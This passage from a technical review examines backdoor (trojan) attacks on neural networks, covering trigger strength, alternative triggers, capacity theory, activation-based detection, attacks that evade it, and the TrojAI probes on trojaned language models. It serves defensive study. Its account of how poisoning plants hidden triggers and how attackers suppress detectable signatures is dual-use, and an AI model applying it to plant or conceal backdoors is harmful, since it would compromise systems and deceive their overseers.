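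Training on a fainter pattern also made the network more sensitive, given enough examples. After training on 1,154 pictures with the dots at a ratio of 0.1, the network gave the target label 44.90% of the time when tested at 0.1, compared with 14.17% for the network trained at 0.2. As with the brightness of the square, making the trigger stronger than in training did not stop it from working. After training on 115 pictures with a Hello Kitty cartoon at a ratio of 0.02, which is nearly invisible, the network gave the target label for 83% of faces with the cartoon at 0.2. It also gave that label for the cartoon pattern alone, without a face.

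These figures show a steep rise but not exactly where it happens, because there are only three test strengths, none between 0.2 and 0.5. Some of the failures may be faces for which the network ranked the target label first but scored it below the system's 0.85 threshold for a match.

*Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) plots a trojan's success rate against the intensity of its trigger and reports a sharp drop "reminiscent of a phase transition". But the researchers appear to have trained a separate network for each intensity, with the number of poisoned images held fixed, so the curve shows that training fails to plant a trojan if the trigger is too faint. It doesn't show how a single trained network responds as its trigger fades.

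*A4O* (2025) reports a similar pattern for three other kinds of trigger, including blended and warped pictures. The success rate fell as the trigger weakened, then dropped sharply once the trigger was very weak.

### How a gradual response can produce a steep curve

Such curves can arise even if nothing inside the network switches on at a certain strength. A toy model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how.

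Suppose that on an ordinary picture, the network's score for the correct label exceeds its score for the target label by a margin m. Some pictures are easier to classify than others, so let the margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. A trigger of strength s takes 20s off the margin of every picture. The picture receives the target label once 20s is greater than m, so

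success rate = Pr[m < 20s] = Φ((20s − 8) / 2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations from the mean.

| Trigger strength s | Taken off the margin | z | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | −2 | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 12 | 2 | 97.7% |

In this imaginary network, each 0.2 increase in trigger strength lowers every margin by the same 4 points, yet the trojan's success rate rises from 2.3% to 97.7% in two steps. The curve is steep because most pictures have similar margins. If the standard deviation of the margins were 0.5 instead of 2, the same rise would take place between strengths of 0.35 and 0.45, although the network would respond to the trigger exactly as before.

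Chen and colleagues' figures follow the model's general shape but do not fit it closely. In the row for 115 pictures, the first two success rates correspond to z values of about −2.1 and 0.1, so raising the ratio by 0.1 increased z by about 2.2. If the response stayed proportional, raising the ratio by another 0.3 would increase z by about 6.5, and the attack would succeed on practically every face. It failed on 2.57% of them. Either the pattern's effect grows more slowly at higher strengths, or a few faces are much harder to flip than they would be under a normal distribution.

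Fading in the trigger on one picture at a time, and noting the strength at which its label flips, would distinguish this gradual response from a true switch. In the toy model, these strengths average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a true switch, they would be nearly the same for every picture.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They shifted a network's internal activations in small steps from their ordinary values towards their triggered ones, and the target label's probability rose smoothly. This is some evidence against a sharp line, but they averaged the probability over 100 pictures. An average can rise smoothly even if each picture's probability jumps, as long as the jumps come at different points, and they did find large differences between pictures in the middle of the range.

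### Wrong patterns and real glasses

The line would also be blurred if a trojan responded to any unusual object, not just the attacker's. Chen and colleagues tested this with wrong triggers, such as different glasses or, when the trigger was a single photograph, a different photograph. The wrong triggers had a success rate of 0% in every experiment, even though the researchers dropped the requirement of a probability above 0.85 for this test and would have counted an uncertain answer.

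The result is less striking than it sounds, because the system chose among 1,283 people, and random guesses would have picked the target less than 0.1% of the time. The test does show that the system had not learned a crude rule such as "anyone in glasses is the target". But Chen and colleagues did not try glasses that increasingly resembled the right pair, so the test doesn't show how close an imitation has to be.

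Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, ran a similar check with ten labels, where a network is more likely to give the attacker's label by chance. They trained a network on small greyscale pictures of clothing with one pattern as the trigger, then tested it with another pattern in the same corner. The network gave the attacker's label for 9% of the pictures, about the rate expected if it ignored the pattern, and the correct label for 89%.

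Even the right trigger varies in uncontrolled ways when it is a real object. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, real glasses worked better for some people than for others. But each person had only five test photographs, so a single photograph changes that person's success rate by 20 points, and small differences between people mean little.

Some of the photographs that set off the trojan were taken from such extreme angles that little more than the side of the glasses was visible. In terms of the toy model, faces differ in how far the trigger has to push them, and the angle changes how hard the glasses push. A trojan can therefore be very specific to one object and still be set off by only some photographs of it.

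### Stable predictions around triggered pictures

Grosse and colleagues found in tests that triggered pictures lie far from the boundary with their original class, so a small disturbance does not tip them back. Some researchers had expected them to lie close to it, because a triggered picture of a stop sign still looks almost entirely like a stop sign.

They made 250 copies of each test picture, added different random noise to each copy, and recorded the labels the network gave. If pₖ is the share of copies that received label k, their measure is the entropy of those shares:

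W(x) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The measure is zero if all 250 copies receive the same label. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if the copies split evenly between two labels, and 2.30 if they spread evenly over ten. A low value means that the network's answer changes little among images close to the picture.

In the first comparison, Grosse and colleagues used a network that classifies clothing, with 15% of its training pictures poisoned. They computed the measure for 25 ordinary and 25 triggered pictures. The triggered pictures had much lower values, especially when the noise was weak, so their labels hardly ever changed. A pattern that the network had not trained on did not have this effect, which suggests that the stability came from the trojan and not just from adding a pattern to the corner. Grosse and colleagues call the effect "backdoor smoothing".

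The average entropy around triggered pictures was lower in networks where the trojan worked better. The researchers trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and left out those whose trojans did worse than chance. Among the rest, this entropy correlated with the trojan's success rate at −0.77. In networks trained on clothing images with an all-to-all trojan, the correlation was −0.58.

The CIFAR-10 results call for some caution because Grosse and colleagues deliberately stopped training those networks early, at about 60% accuracy on ordinary pictures, to avoid overfitting. If a network is often wrong about ordinary pictures, its predictions on them will probably also be unstable, which would make triggered pictures look stable by comparison. The clothing networks reached about 90%, so this concern is weaker for them.

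A trojan can survive random noise even when moving the patch by three pixels can defeat it, because noise leaves the patch where it is and almost none of the noise points in the direction that would remove it. Suppose the trigger is nine white pixels on a black corner of a 28×28 greyscale picture, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Erasing it is a change of length √9 = 3 in one particular direction. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every pixel has a total length of about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, nearly as long, but it is spread over 784 directions. It typically moves the picture only about 0.1 in the direction that erases the trigger, a thirtieth of the distance needed.

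*Gradient Shaping* (2023) defines the "trigger effective radius" as the smallest change to the trigger area of a triggered image that changes the network's label, averaged over many images. It therefore measures change in the worst direction instead of a random one. The radius is small if only a near-perfect copy of the trigger works. A trojan could have a small radius and still have low entropy under random noise, so Grosse and colleagues' result doesn't show that the trigger can vary much.

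Tests with very strong noise show that the region of inputs with the target label can extend far beyond pictures with the trigger. Erichson and colleagues gave networks pure random noise at ten times the intensity of the trigger. An unpoisoned ResNet for CIFAR-10 was more than 95% confident of some label for 18.9% of these inputs, while a network with a patch trojan was that confident for 99.9% of them. In a smaller example with four classes, the network's scores drifted towards the target label as the noise increased. The network therefore can't have learned to give the target label only when the patch is present. This doesn't mean that ordinary photographs are close to setting off the trojan, because the noise looks nothing like a photograph.

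### Other patterns that produce the target label

Abad and colleagues (2026) argue that a trojan has many triggers besides the trained one. They planted four kinds of trojan in two network architectures, using three collections of small images. They then searched for "alternative triggers", small changes to an image's pixels that produce the target label without resembling the original trigger. They adjusted the pixels step by step, both to raise the target label's score and to push the network's internal activations in the direction the original trigger moves them.

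When each pixel could change by at most 32 on a scale of 255, the search succeeded for 63% to 100% of pictures, depending on the network and the trojan. The success rate was above 90% for most combinations.

In the more important test, Abad and colleagues applied methods meant to remove the trojan to trojaned networks, which reduced the original trigger's success rate to about chance. They report in the paper's introduction that alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time, but their detailed results for two published repair methods are lower. After one, the original triggers worked 9% to 21% of the time and the alternatives 74% to 87%. After the other, the figures were 8% to 10% and 63% to 85%.

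If the other patterns that cause misclassification work by activating the trojan, neutralising the known trigger leaves most of the danger in place. But they may just be ordinary adversarial examples, which also work on unpoisoned networks, and the evidence does not distinguish the two well.

One difficulty is that guiding the search with the trojan's internal direction did not raise the success rate. Abad and colleagues also ran a plain adversarial search, which aims only for the target label. On ResNet-18, with the same limit on pixel changes, the plain search matched or slightly beat the guided one in all 12 combinations of trojan and dataset. For the patch trojan on TinyImageNet, for example, the plain search succeeded for 93.20% of images and the guided search for 89.48%.

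The guided search produced activations more closely aligned with the trojan's direction, but it was built to do so, and some of this alignment may reflect ordinary features of the target class.

Abad and colleagues did not run the same search on a clean network as a control. They did put the original triggers on pictures given to clean networks, and the success rate was close to chance. This shows that the triggers have little effect without poisoning, but not that an optimised pattern would fail on a clean network. The patterns are also optimised separately for each picture, like most adversarial examples, whereas an ordinary trigger works on almost any picture. The paper leaves the search for a single alternative pattern that works on many pictures to future work.

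Grosse and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the missing control, and their results suggest the opposite. On both clean and poisoned networks, they ran a program that searches a trained network for one pattern that forces a given label on many pictures. In both kinds of network, it found patterns that forced the chosen label every time on pictures not used in the search. Predictions were as stable around these patterns as around trained triggers. Grosse and colleagues conclude that one cannot reliably tell whether such a pattern is a planted trigger without knowing what was in the training data.

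The theoretical argument for alternative triggers also doesn't show that poisoning creates a special weakness. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, which ResNet-18 reduces to 512 before its last layer. Many different changes to the pixels can therefore have the same effect on those 512 numbers as the trigger does. This makes it plausible that more than one trigger can activate a trojan, but a clean network compresses its pictures just as much.

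One result does suggest that the trojan is some distance from ordinary pictures. When Abad and colleagues searched for any wrong label, the target label was among the least common outcomes, making up about 1% of them for the warping trojan on CIFAR-10. The search tends to cross the nearest boundary, which for most pictures leads to some other class, while the trained trigger moves the picture a long way in one particular direction.

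### Trojans that usually fail, by design

Riaz and Yu made trojans that usually fail, whereas most attackers in these experiments wanted the trigger to work every time. They took networks in which the trigger worked reliably and trained them further on triggered pictures with their correct labels. After each pass through the data, they measured the trigger's success rate, and stopped once it fell below a ceiling chosen in advance. They did this with patches, blended patterns and two subtler kinds of trigger, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German road signs. The success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off, while accuracy on clean images changed little.

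Networks can therefore learn a trojan without a near-perfect success rate, and the attacker chooses whether to aim for one. An attacker might prefer a low rate because a weaker response is harder for purpose-built detectors to notice. A trojan with a low rate can still be useful. Riaz and Yu assume that the attacker keeps a copy of the network, privately tests many triggered pictures on it, and presents only one that works.

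In the toy model, a weakened trojan can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose the full trigger originally takes 20 off the margin, which flips practically every picture, and further training reduces that effect to 4. The trigger now flips only 2.3% of pictures, but it still removes half of the average picture's margin of 8, so the attacker needs only a small additional change to flip it.

Riaz and Yu's measurements are consistent with this. They used an adversarial search to alter pictures until the network gave them the target label. The search needed about two steps for triggered pictures that had not set off the weakened trojan, compared with an average of about 30 for ordinary pictures on a clean network.

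The comparison changes two things, because the second set of pictures had the trigger and the second network had the trojan. Running the search on triggered pictures in a clean network would separate their effects. However, the patch alone is unlikely to shorten the search by 28 steps in a network that wasn't trained to respond to it, so most of the difference probably comes from the trojan. This kind of test would also help with Abad and colleagues' alternative triggers, since it measures how much easier poisoning makes the search, not just whether the search succeeds.

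### Which kinds of sharpness the evidence supports

The evidence for a sharp line is strongest for differences between objects. A network can learn to respond to one pair of glasses or one pattern and ignore others, although none of these experiments mapped how the response changes between a wrong trigger and the right one. The network can also be sharply selective about position when the trigger never moves in training, but an attacker can remove this selectivity by varying the trigger's position.

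The experiments show that the share of images whose label flips rises steeply as the trigger gets stronger. This does not establish that the network contains a switch, because a response that grows steadily would produce the same kind of curve. The experiments so far have not tested closely spaced trigger strengths or reported results for individual images instead of averages, though both would be fairly easy to do.

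The idea that only the trained trigger produces the target label has the weakest support. Heavy noise and optimised patterns can produce it too, but optimised patterns also work on clean networks, and it is not clear how many of these other ways of producing the label come from the poisoning. *Lilith* (2026), which studies triggers that differ between training and use, reports that it is still unclear which properties of a network's internal representations let an unseen trigger work.

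## What does a poisoned network learn inside?

The smallest trojan needs three weights. Suppose a picture consists of three numbers, and the third is zero in every ordinary picture, like the corner pixel that is always dark in the handwritten digits. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. It outputs "speed limit" if the total is positive and "stop" if it is negative. The table compares a clean classifier with a trojaned one.

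| Picture | Score with weights (1, −1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 0), a speed limit | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 5, 0), a stop sign | −3 | −3 |
| (2, 5, 1), the same stop sign with the trigger | −3 | 7 |

The two classifiers agree on every ordinary picture because the third number is zero, so the third weight has no effect. A trigger that sets the third number to 1 adds 10 to the trojaned classifier's score, so the classifier labels any stop sign with an ordinary score above −10 as a speed limit. This trojan is conditional and hidden but not sharp, because a trigger at half strength adds 5 and the response is therefore gradual, as in the toy model of trigger strength.

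Poisoned training data produces the third weight easily. Write y = +1 for "speed limit" and y = −1 for "stop", and let p be the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. With the usual loss function and a step size η, one training step on a picture x changes the third weight by

Δw₃ = η · p · y · x₃

On an ordinary picture x₃ is zero, so the third weight does not change. On a stop sign with the trigger and a false "speed limit" label, x₃ and y are both 1, so the third weight goes up. If training starts from (1, −1, 0), the poisoned picture (2, 5, 1) has a score of −3 and p is about 0.95. A step size of 0.1 then raises the third weight by about 0.095. The same step also moves the first two weights in the wrong direction, but training on ordinary stop signs corrects them. Ordinary pictures never lower the third weight, so a few poisoned pictures are enough if the training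 program goes through them often.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect in a real linear classifier trained to tell 7s from 1s. The trigger was a small patch in the bottom right corner of the image, and poisoning increased the weights in that corner.

A linear classifier can hold only simple trojans. A trigger changes each class's score by a fixed amount, whatever the image, so the same trigger cannot make the classifier label stop signs as speed limits and speed limits as stop signs. Cinà and colleagues therefore gave each class its own trigger. The all-to-all trojan that Gu and colleagues planted in a digit network, with one trigger for all ten digits, needs a network with more layers.

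### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out a general condition for such trojans in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. It depends on what they call memorization capacity, the number of extra rules a type of classifier can hold on top of the correct one.

Let h* be the correct rule and H the set of classifiers that training can choose from. Take k sets of possible inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, that do not overlap. H can memorise these sets if, for every way of giving them labels b₁ to bₖ (each +1 or −1), it contains a classifier ĥ with

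ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1

The probability is over ordinary inputs. The memorization capacity is the largest k for which this is possible.

In the three-number example, let X₁ be the set of stop signs with the trigger, and suppose all ordinary scores lie between −10 and 10. With the third weight set to 10, the classifier labels every picture in X₁ "speed limit". With it set to −10, the classifier labels them all "stop". Neither setting changes the label of an ordinary picture, so the capacity is at least 1. More generally, if each picture has d numbers but ordinary pictures vary in only s independent directions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s.

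To apply this to trojans, Manoj and Blum count only sets that an attacker could create by adding an allowed trigger to pictures outside the target class. They prove that some trigger gives a successful attack if this capacity is at least 1, and that no attack can succeed if it is zero. A capacity of k allows k trojans with different triggers in the same classifier.

The proof of the first theorem uses the same reasoning that normally reassures developers. With enough examples, a classifier that makes no errors on a random sample will also make few on new examples from the same source. If the capacity is at least 1, at least one classifier in H makes no errors on either the clean or the poisoned training pictures, and the learner picks one of these. The reasoning applies separately to the clean and poisoned pictures, so the chosen classifier has both high clean accuracy and a high attack success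 rate.

For the second theorem, suppose an attack succeeds and consider the set of all triggered pictures. If ordinary data contained such pictures with positive probability, the trojan would mislabel them and lower clean accuracy by about that much. A successful attack, as the theorem defines it, can bring clean errors as close to zero as desired, so the probability must be zero. This is a strict form of NIST's requirement that a trigger be rare. The correct rule and the trojaned classifier agree on ordinary data but give the triggered pictures opposite labels. H can therefore memorise the set, and the capacity is at least 1.

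The spare capacity can be zero. If ordinary data fills a solid region, with some pictures near every point of it, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through zero has no unused direction in which to hide a rule. In the three-number example, the third number would then vary in ordinary pictures too, and a third weight of 10 would cause mistakes on them. More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when ordinary data covers every possible input. Manoj and Blum's example is a classifier that labels the numbers from 0 to 1 and may switch labels a limited number of times along the way. If the correct rule switches once and the classifier may switch five times, it can use the other four switches to change the labels of two isolated points, which a random test will almost never include.

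The number of poisoned examples the theory requires does not depend on the number of clean ones. It grows with the complexity of H and with the reliability the attacker wants, so the poisoning rate can be tiny in a large enough training set. The attacker also doesn't always have to know the data. For linear classifiers that use many more numbers per picture than are needed to describe the data, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability. In the 2021 paper, the required count of numbers per picture, d, grows in proportion to s log(s/δ)/γ², where δ is the allowed chance of failure and γ is the smallest distance between an ordinary picture and the boundary. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) reduces this to (s + log(1/δ))/γ². For s = 100 and δ = 0.01, the new expression is about a ninth of the old one, ignoring the unknown constants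 in both.

The theory doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. It assumes two labels and a learner that finds a classifier with the fewest possible training errors. Its guarantee also depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity that Manoj and Blum note cannot explain why neural networks do well on new data. For a network with millions of weights, such a bound would typically require far more poisoned pictures than the 20 that were enough for the checkerboard attack. The theorems also don't describe how gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches a solution, or where in a network the extra rule ends up.

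### Filters and neurons that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues looked for the extra rule inside their networks. The first layer of an image network usually consists of filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture. Unlike in the linear example, no weight belongs to the corner pixel alone, so the network has to detect the trigger as a pattern. When Gu and colleagues displayed the 16 first-layer filters of digit networks with an all-to-all trojan, some filters appeared to be dedicated to the trigger, whether it was a single bright pixel or a small pattern.

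They found no such filters in the road-sign networks, which they attribute to signs and their stickers appearing at many sizes and angles. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes, so the network may assemble its response to the sticker over several layers.

The last of the filter layers did respond to the sticker. Using the network with random wrong labels, Gu and colleagues averaged the layer's activations separately over ordinary signs and stickered signs, then subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons stood out. They describe these neurons as active "if and only if" the trigger is present, and all other neurons as unaffected. The averages can't quite establish that, because a neuron that responds weakly to a few ordinary signs would still average close to zero.

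Retraining on Swedish signs left the filter layers unchanged, so these neurons help explain why the trojan survived. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same neurons were active when they showed the retrained network Swedish signs with stickers on them.

Gu and colleagues strengthened their attack by multiplying the weights leading into these neurons by k, which tests whether the neurons carry the trojan. The accuracy gap between ordinary and stickered Swedish signs widened from 13.3 points to 21.6 at k = 10 and 28.1 at k = 50, so the neurons contribute to the errors. Raising k from 50 to 100 added only half a point.

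Even at k = 10, amplifying the neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs by 3.6 points, which suggests that they are not purely trigger detectors. If they were inactive on every ordinary sign both before and after the change, amplifying them would have no effect on those signs. Some of the neurons may respond slightly to ordinary Swedish signs, or the larger weights may have activated some that had been inactive.

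*Fine-Pruning* (2018) uses the same observation to repair networks. Its method removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, then trains the remaining network further on clean data. This eliminated the trojan completely in most of the paper's experiments with a fixed target label. For a road-sign trojan that only had to cause any wrong label, it cut the success rate from 99% to 29%. When the attacker had planned for the pruning, the rate fell from 90% to 37%, and further training alone worked equally well. That suggests this trojan depended less on neurons that clean pictures leave inactive.

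### Triggered pictures in feature space

A trojan can leave traces in the network's activations even if no single neuron is devoted to the trigger. The activations in one layer form a list of numbers, or a point in feature space. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, compared 5,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures with 500 poisoned ones that had the same label. The two groups overlapped in their raw pixels but separated clearly in a late layer of the trained network.

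Their explanation is that the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so training strengthens any feature that responds to it. To measure the separation, they take the features R(x) of all training pictures with one label, subtract the average R̄, and find the direction v in which the features vary most. Each picture then gets an outlier score:

τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

If the poisoned pictures lie far from the rest, they stretch the data in their own direction, and v will point roughly towards them. In one experiment, pictures of cars with a brown pixel were labelled "cat". Adding them to the real cats moved the average feature vector, which has a length of about 89, by only 7.3. But the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose from 892 to 1,031.

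Tran and colleagues also prove when this is certain to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the pictures with one label, and let σ bound the standard deviation of both groups in every direction. The scores separate the groups almost completely if the distance Δ between their averages satisfies

Δ² ≥ 6σ² / ε

At a share of 5%, the condition requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart. At 0.4%, the share in the checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10, it requires about 39. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work at smaller distances. Still, a few poisoned pictures are harder to find this way because they add little to the overall spread.

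Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from a similar idea. The network gives a stop sign bearing the trigger the same label as a real speed-limit sign, but for different reasons, so their activations should differ. The researchers took all training examples with one label, reduced their activations in the last hidden layer to a few dimensions, and had a program split them into two clusters. In tests on handwritten digits, road signs and movie reviews, the poisoned examples fell into a different cluster from the legitimate ones more than 99% of the time. Unpoisoned classes tended to split into two clusters of about equal size.

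These experiments do not isolate the effect of the trigger, because the poisoned pictures also come from a different class. When the researchers averaged the pictures in each cluster of the class "0", one average looked like a 0 and the other like a 9 with the trigger. The clusters might therefore partly reflect the difference between 0s and 9s. Mislabelled 9s without the trigger would be a useful control.

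### Attacks that reduce the separation

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests the outlier scores on an attack that does not rely on mislabelled pictures with a visible trigger. The target class had about 800 pictures, including 100 poisoned ones, and the test flagged the 135 with the highest scores. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned pictures. Flagging 135 at random would have caught more than a dozen poisoned ones, so these pictures must have been unusually close to the middle of the class, at least along the direction measured. In the best case, the test flagged almost half of the poisoned pictures.

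Subtle triggers can also make the features of poisoned and clean images harder to separate when the poisoned images have false labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering does not separate the two groups well when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel. Tran and colleagues did find a separation with single-pixel triggers, but only along the feature vectors' direction of greatest variation. When they compared only the vectors' lengths, the groups overlapped substantially. The evidence for a distinct trigger feature therefore depends partly on the statistic used.

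An attacker can also try to suppress the separation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that it appears across a diverse set of earlier attacks. They then designed poisoned data to penalise a strong link between the trigger and the target label, which makes the trigger less likely to become a dominant feature. They also varied how they planted the trigger, which kept the attack success rate high. A network can therefore have a reliable trojan even if its internal representations of triggered pictures are not far from those of ordinary ones.

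Some patterns can force a label on a network that was never poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to pictures with such patterns and could not distinguish them from clean pictures. Many sets of only clean pictures looked more suspicious than sets that included both kinds. This fits the idea that training on poisoned data creates the separation between pictures with triggers and clean ones, although these patterns may also differ from planted triggers in other ways.

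### The TrojAI interpretability experiments

The most recent attempts to find trojans in a network's activations come from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting and removing trojans. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two experiments on language models and one on an image classifier.

In the first experiment, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for a separate trojan feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The researchers used one clean question-answering model and one trojaned model whose trigger was the word "playfully". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers, and some features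 seemed to match concepts such as quantity or music.

They then recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as a year or a city name, in texts with and without the trigger. To compare two sets of active features A and B, they computed the overlap

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. A trojan feature should reduce the overlap between triggered and ordinary texts in the trojaned model more than in the clean one. In several layers it was indeed lower, but it was also lower for texts with "talkative", a harmless control word. The experiment therefore found no clear trojan feature. With only one trojaned model, and features read only at neutral words, it could easily have missed one.

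The second experiment gave the researchers more help, because they already knew the triggers. They used 40 language models trained with trojans that respond to a fixed phrase with another fixed phrase. For each layer, they averaged the final activations over texts that set off the trojan and over texts that did not, and took the difference:

v = mean(active) − mean(inactive)

A linear probe scores a new text by taking the dot product of the text's activations with v. This resembles the third coordinate of the linear example, except that the researchers have to find the direction. They rated each probe by the probability that a random text that sets off the trojan scores higher than a random text that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance. For the best layer of each trojan, the mean was 0.935 and the median 0.993.

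The probes mostly stopped improving after the fourth of 32 layers. In some runs, the ordinary texts ended with the last word of the trigger, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word. In those runs, the probes did no better than chance on the model's input but improved over the next few layers, which suggests that the early layers combine the trigger's words into a single signal.

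It is less clear whether the probes detect the trojan's rule or the reply the model is about to produce. The best probes averaged 0.998 when training had placed the reply immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later in the text. A language model uses its activations at the last word to predict the next one, so a probe may just be detecting the reply when it comes right after the trigger.

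Reese and colleagues describe an attempt to turn the rule learned by the image classifier, which had 16 trojans, into a picture that people can recognise. A program searched for a pattern that raised the target label's score, a second network captioned the pattern, and an image generator used the caption to redraw it. A hundred people then tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. They recognised the clownfish trigger 92% of the time and the fork 85%, but elephant skin only 5%. The fork trojan worked on just 30.8% of pictures and the elephant-skin trojan on all of them, so a reliable trojan isn't necessarily easier to describe. Elephant skin was a texture applied to the whole picture, while the method was designed for patches.

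### When training picks up the trojan

The linear example suggests that a network should learn a trojan faster when more of the training pictures are poisoned or the trigger is stronger. Each poisoned picture raises the third weight, so at first the weight grows in proportion to the poisoning rate. If the trigger sets the third number to 2 instead of 1, each step raises the weight twice as much and each unit of weight adds twice as much to the score, so the trigger's effect grows four times as fast.

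Cinà and colleagues tested these factors by training classifiers on a combined loss:

loss on clean pictures + β · loss on poisoned pictures + λ · penalty for large weights

They raised β, the weight on the poisoned pictures, from 0 to 1 and plotted the loss on new pictures containing the trigger. This backdoor learning curve, as they called it, shows how much weight the poisoned pictures need before the classifier learns the trojan, not how long training takes. The loss fell faster with more poisoned pictures, larger or more visible triggers, and more flexible classifiers.

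A strong penalty on large weights slowed the learning. With some settings, classifiers were accurate on ordinary pictures but mostly ignored the trigger, although a larger trigger left fewer such settings. A calculation in Manoj and Blum's paper explains part of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the learner wants every stop sign to score −1 or less and every picture labelled "speed limit" to score 1 or more. To fit a poisoned stop sign, the trigger must add at least 2 to its score. A trigger of length L can add at most L times the length of the weight vector w, so

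‖w‖ ≥ 2 / L

A small trigger therefore needs large weights, which the penalty discourages.

Cinà and colleagues also trained two deep networks on photographs in ten classes and varied the number of passes through the data. The results are in per cent.

| Network | Passes | Triggered pictures given the attacker's label, 5% poisoned | The same, 15% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
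| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6 | 88.0 | 95.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6 | 88.9 | 97.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0 | 94.4 | 97.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7 | 95.1 | 98.8 |

Tripling the poisoned share helped the attacker more than training for five times as long. After ten passes at the lower share, ResNet-18 classified ordinary pictures well but had learned the trojan only partly. Both networks started with weights from earlier training and only the trojan was entirely new to them, so this result doesn't show that networks generally learn ordinary classes first.

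*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that networks often fit poisoned examples before clean ones. An earlier study had instead found networks more accurate on clean examples early in training, but according to the 2021 paper it covered only simple attacks of the kind Gu and colleagues used. The order matters for cleaning the data during training, because one existing defence repeatedly keeps the examples with the lowest loss, assuming that poisoned ones are harder to fit. If the network fits the poisoned examples first, this defence would keep them and discard clean ones.

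## Why does held-out testing miss a trojan?

A held-out test estimates a network's average error on pictures from one source, and a trojan can raise that average only as often as its trigger turns up there. Let q be the share of pictures from the source that contain the trigger, e₀ the error rate on ordinary pictures and e₁ the error rate on triggered ones. Then

expected error = (1 − q) · e₀ + q · e₁

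A trojan adds at most q to the average error, where q is the share of pictures that contain the trigger. Suppose a network misclassifies 0.5% of ordinary pictures and all triggered pictures, and one picture in a million contains the trigger. Its expected error is 0.5001%. Chance variation between test sets would hide such a small increase unless the tester had billions of labelled pictures.

### The chance of never meeting the trigger

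A tester might still hope to come across a triggered picture and notice its strange label. If the test pictures are independent draws from the source, each one lacks the trigger with probability 1 − q. The chance that all n of them lack it is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

The table gives this chance for three sizes of test set.

| Pictures with the trigger | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
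| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If one picture in a million contains the trigger, a test on 10,000 pictures has a 99% chance of including no triggered pictures. A test on a million pictures would include one on average, but it still has a 37% chance of including none.

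The same formula limits what a developer can conclude from a perfect score. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives about 3/n, which is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of a network that makes no mistakes in n tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report an operation as free of complications. For a classifier with no mistakes in 10,000 tests, the upper limit is 0.03%, which would mean 300 failures a day if it classified a million pictures daily.

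Image classifiers rarely get a perfect score, which makes a trojan harder to notice. A network with a 0.5% error rate makes about 50 mistakes in 10,000 tests, and a triggered picture would add just one more. To find the trojan, the tester would have to look at that picture and suspect that the sticker caused the mistake. The percentages in the table therefore understate the chance of missing a trojan.

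### The bright pixel in the digit test

A larger test set would not have helped against the bright-pixel trojans in handwritten digits. The corner pixel is dark in every original picture, so no held-out set taken from that collection would contain the trigger.

The test could still reveal side effects on ordinary digits, but the all-to-all network's error was only 0.02 percentage points away from the honest network's, and on the lower side. On about 10,000 pictures, an error rate near 0.5% has a standard error of

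√(0.005 × 0.995 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0007

That is 0.07 percentage points, more than three times the gap, and a user without a clean network for comparison would not know the gap existed.

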